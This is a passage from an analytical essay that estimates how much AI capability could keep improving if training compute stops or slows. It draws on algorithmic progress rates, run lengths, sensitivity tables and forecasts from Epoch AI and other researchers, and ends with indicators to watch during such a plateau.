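A company well behind the leaders could plan with a catch-up rate, but applying that rate to the leaders makes the estimated total more than four times too large, even after allowing for the fade.

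Ho and colleagues write that algorithmic progress alone could raise capability by about 0.3 of their units a year, even with training compute held fixed. That figure can mislead because it comes from years in which compute for experiments was growing rapidly. At their central estimate, efficiency grows sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years. If compute for experiments also stops growing, the fade formula gives about 11-fold over the same period.

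The last error works in the opposite direction. The estimate assumes that longer training runs don't reduce the compute available for experiments, which is true only if developers release fewer models as runs get longer. A company that divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024 and kept the same release schedule would have to cut its other research compute by 17%, which would lower the total from 8.9 to 7.9. With MiniMax's larger share for final runs, the cut would be 46% and the total 6.3.

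### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input of the middle three-year case at a time. Changing the earlier rate of algorithmic progress also changes the trend used to convert the gain to months.

| Input | Middle value | Tested values | Total gain | Months of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress before the plateau | 3-fold a year | 1.5 to 10 | 4.8 to 26 | 9 to 10 |
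| Run length before the plateau | 7 months | 9 to 3 | 6.9 to 21 | 9 to 13 |
| Extra repairs | 1.3 | 1 to 2 | 6.8 to 14 | 9 to 12 |
| Run length in the plateau | 18 months | 9 to 24 | 5.8 to 9.4 | 8 to 10 |
| Text for the longer run | all new | partly repeated | 6.2 to 7.1 | 8 to 9 |
| Value of extra experiments (λ) | 1 | 0.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Growth of training compute before the plateau | 5-fold a year | 6 to 4 | 8.9 | 9 to 11 |

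The rate of algorithmic progress has by far the largest effect on the total but hardly changes the number of months. If methods had been improving tenfold a year, they would improve more during the plateau, but each month of the old trend would also have brought more progress. Estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten, which greatly affects the multiple but has very little effect on how far progress would fall behind.

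The estimate in months depends more on how long training runs already are. If leading runs still take three months, the middle case gains another four months of progress. Fixing training mistakes matters nearly as much. Even if fixes gave a fourfold gain, which is Redwood's limit and well above any gain measured in code that a competent team had already tuned, the total gain would be 27-fold, equivalent to about 15 months of progress.

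The range for text comes from the earlier estimates for repeating Chinchilla's data. A developer short of good text would lose roughly a quarter of the gain.

### If compute slows instead of stopping

If Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is right, compute growth is more likely to slow than to stop. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.49-fold a year. Even on a constant budget, the stock of compute would eventually grow at about that rate, ignoring chips that wear out.

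Suppose compute grows 1.5-fold a year and the middle case's other inputs stay the same. An 18-month run that starts a year and a half into the slowdown then has 1.8 times as many chips (measured by combined speed). Its methods are 3.3 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 2.65 times, because researchers have had more chips for experiments. The total gain after three years is 20-fold, equal to 13 months of progress at the earlier pace, instead of 8.9-fold. After five years it is about 130-fold instead of 16-fold. Even slow growth in compute therefore adds more over five years than all the extra repairs in the high case.

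Whitfill and colleagues estimate how many years slower compute growth would delay AI progress. They used OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed compute would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. On that path, compute growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028. Models that can do month-long tasks are delayed by four years at a 50% success rate and by seven years at 80%.

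Harder milestones come later, so more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves, each doubling of the time horizon takes 14 months instead of seven, which adds seven months to the delay. The delays are also longer if extra compute brings diminishing returns, and the tests on Llama and Qwen models showed weak signs of this. With diminishing returns, models that can complete week-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrive seven years late instead of two.

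The calendar dates are less reliable than this pattern because they extend a trend that ended in 2025 and depend on one company's plans. OpenAI has since been expanding quickly, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing capacity to grow about fourfold again in 2026.

### If AI research keeps progress from fading

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress on a fixed stock of chips would stop slowing if each point gained on the capabilities index raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the current figure is 9%, which would make the middle total 12 instead of 8.9 after three years, and 34 instead of 16 after five.

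At exactly 15%, methods would keep improving threefold a year. Runs of about 11 months would then be best, and the total would be 20 after three years and 180 after five. The three-year total equals only 13 months of progress at the earlier trend, because growing compute had contributed more than better methods. Research would have to move much faster than before to make up the difference. In an August 2025 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%, though neither group was asked about a world without new chips.

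The same paper also describes an extreme case in the other direction, in which better methods help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In its example, effective compute is

min(A, T) × T

where A is the efficiency of the method and T the training compute. If both start at 1 and longer runs raise T to 2.57, methods stop helping once A also reaches 2.57. Before repairs, the total then stays at 6.6 for good, whereas in the middle case it reaches 12.5 after five years. Gundlach's experiments make some version of this plausible. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, developers may have found methods that work best at large scale precisely because they were scaling up. With compute fixed, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

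### Signs to watch for in a plateau

The cases would be hard to tell apart at first. The table gives each case in points on the capabilities index, which rose 14 points a year before the plateau.

| Case | Points after 1 year | Points after 3 years | Points a year in years 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Middle | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| High | 11 | 24 | 3 |
| Middle, with AI research at the 15% threshold | 4 | 20 | 7 |

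A year into the plateau, an observer couldn't distinguish the middle case from one in which AI research keeps progress going, and methods developed before the plateau would make the two even harder to tell apart. Fast progress in the first year would mostly suggest that training runs had been short or badly flawed. Progress in the fourth and fifth years is more informative, because by then developers have used up the one-time gains.

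Other signs could help sooner:

- The dates on which developers start and finish their largest runs. If runs stay near seven months, most of the gain from longer training is missing.
- The efficiency of old and new methods at several model sizes. If new methods help only in the largest runs, progress is likely to stall on a fixed stock of chips.
- The division of research compute between experiments, final runs and AI agents. A shrinking share for experiments would point to slower progress later, unless the agents make up for it.
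- Scores on narrow optimization tasks compared with scores on broader work. AI systems might speed up the search for faster training code without improving as quickly at anything else.
- The source of each improvement. Repeated reports of large repairs to old code would mean that more waste had remained than the middle case assumes.

Outsiders currently can't see most of this. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and a breakdown of research spending over time. They also suggest a cheap survey that would be directly relevant to a compute plateau. It would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
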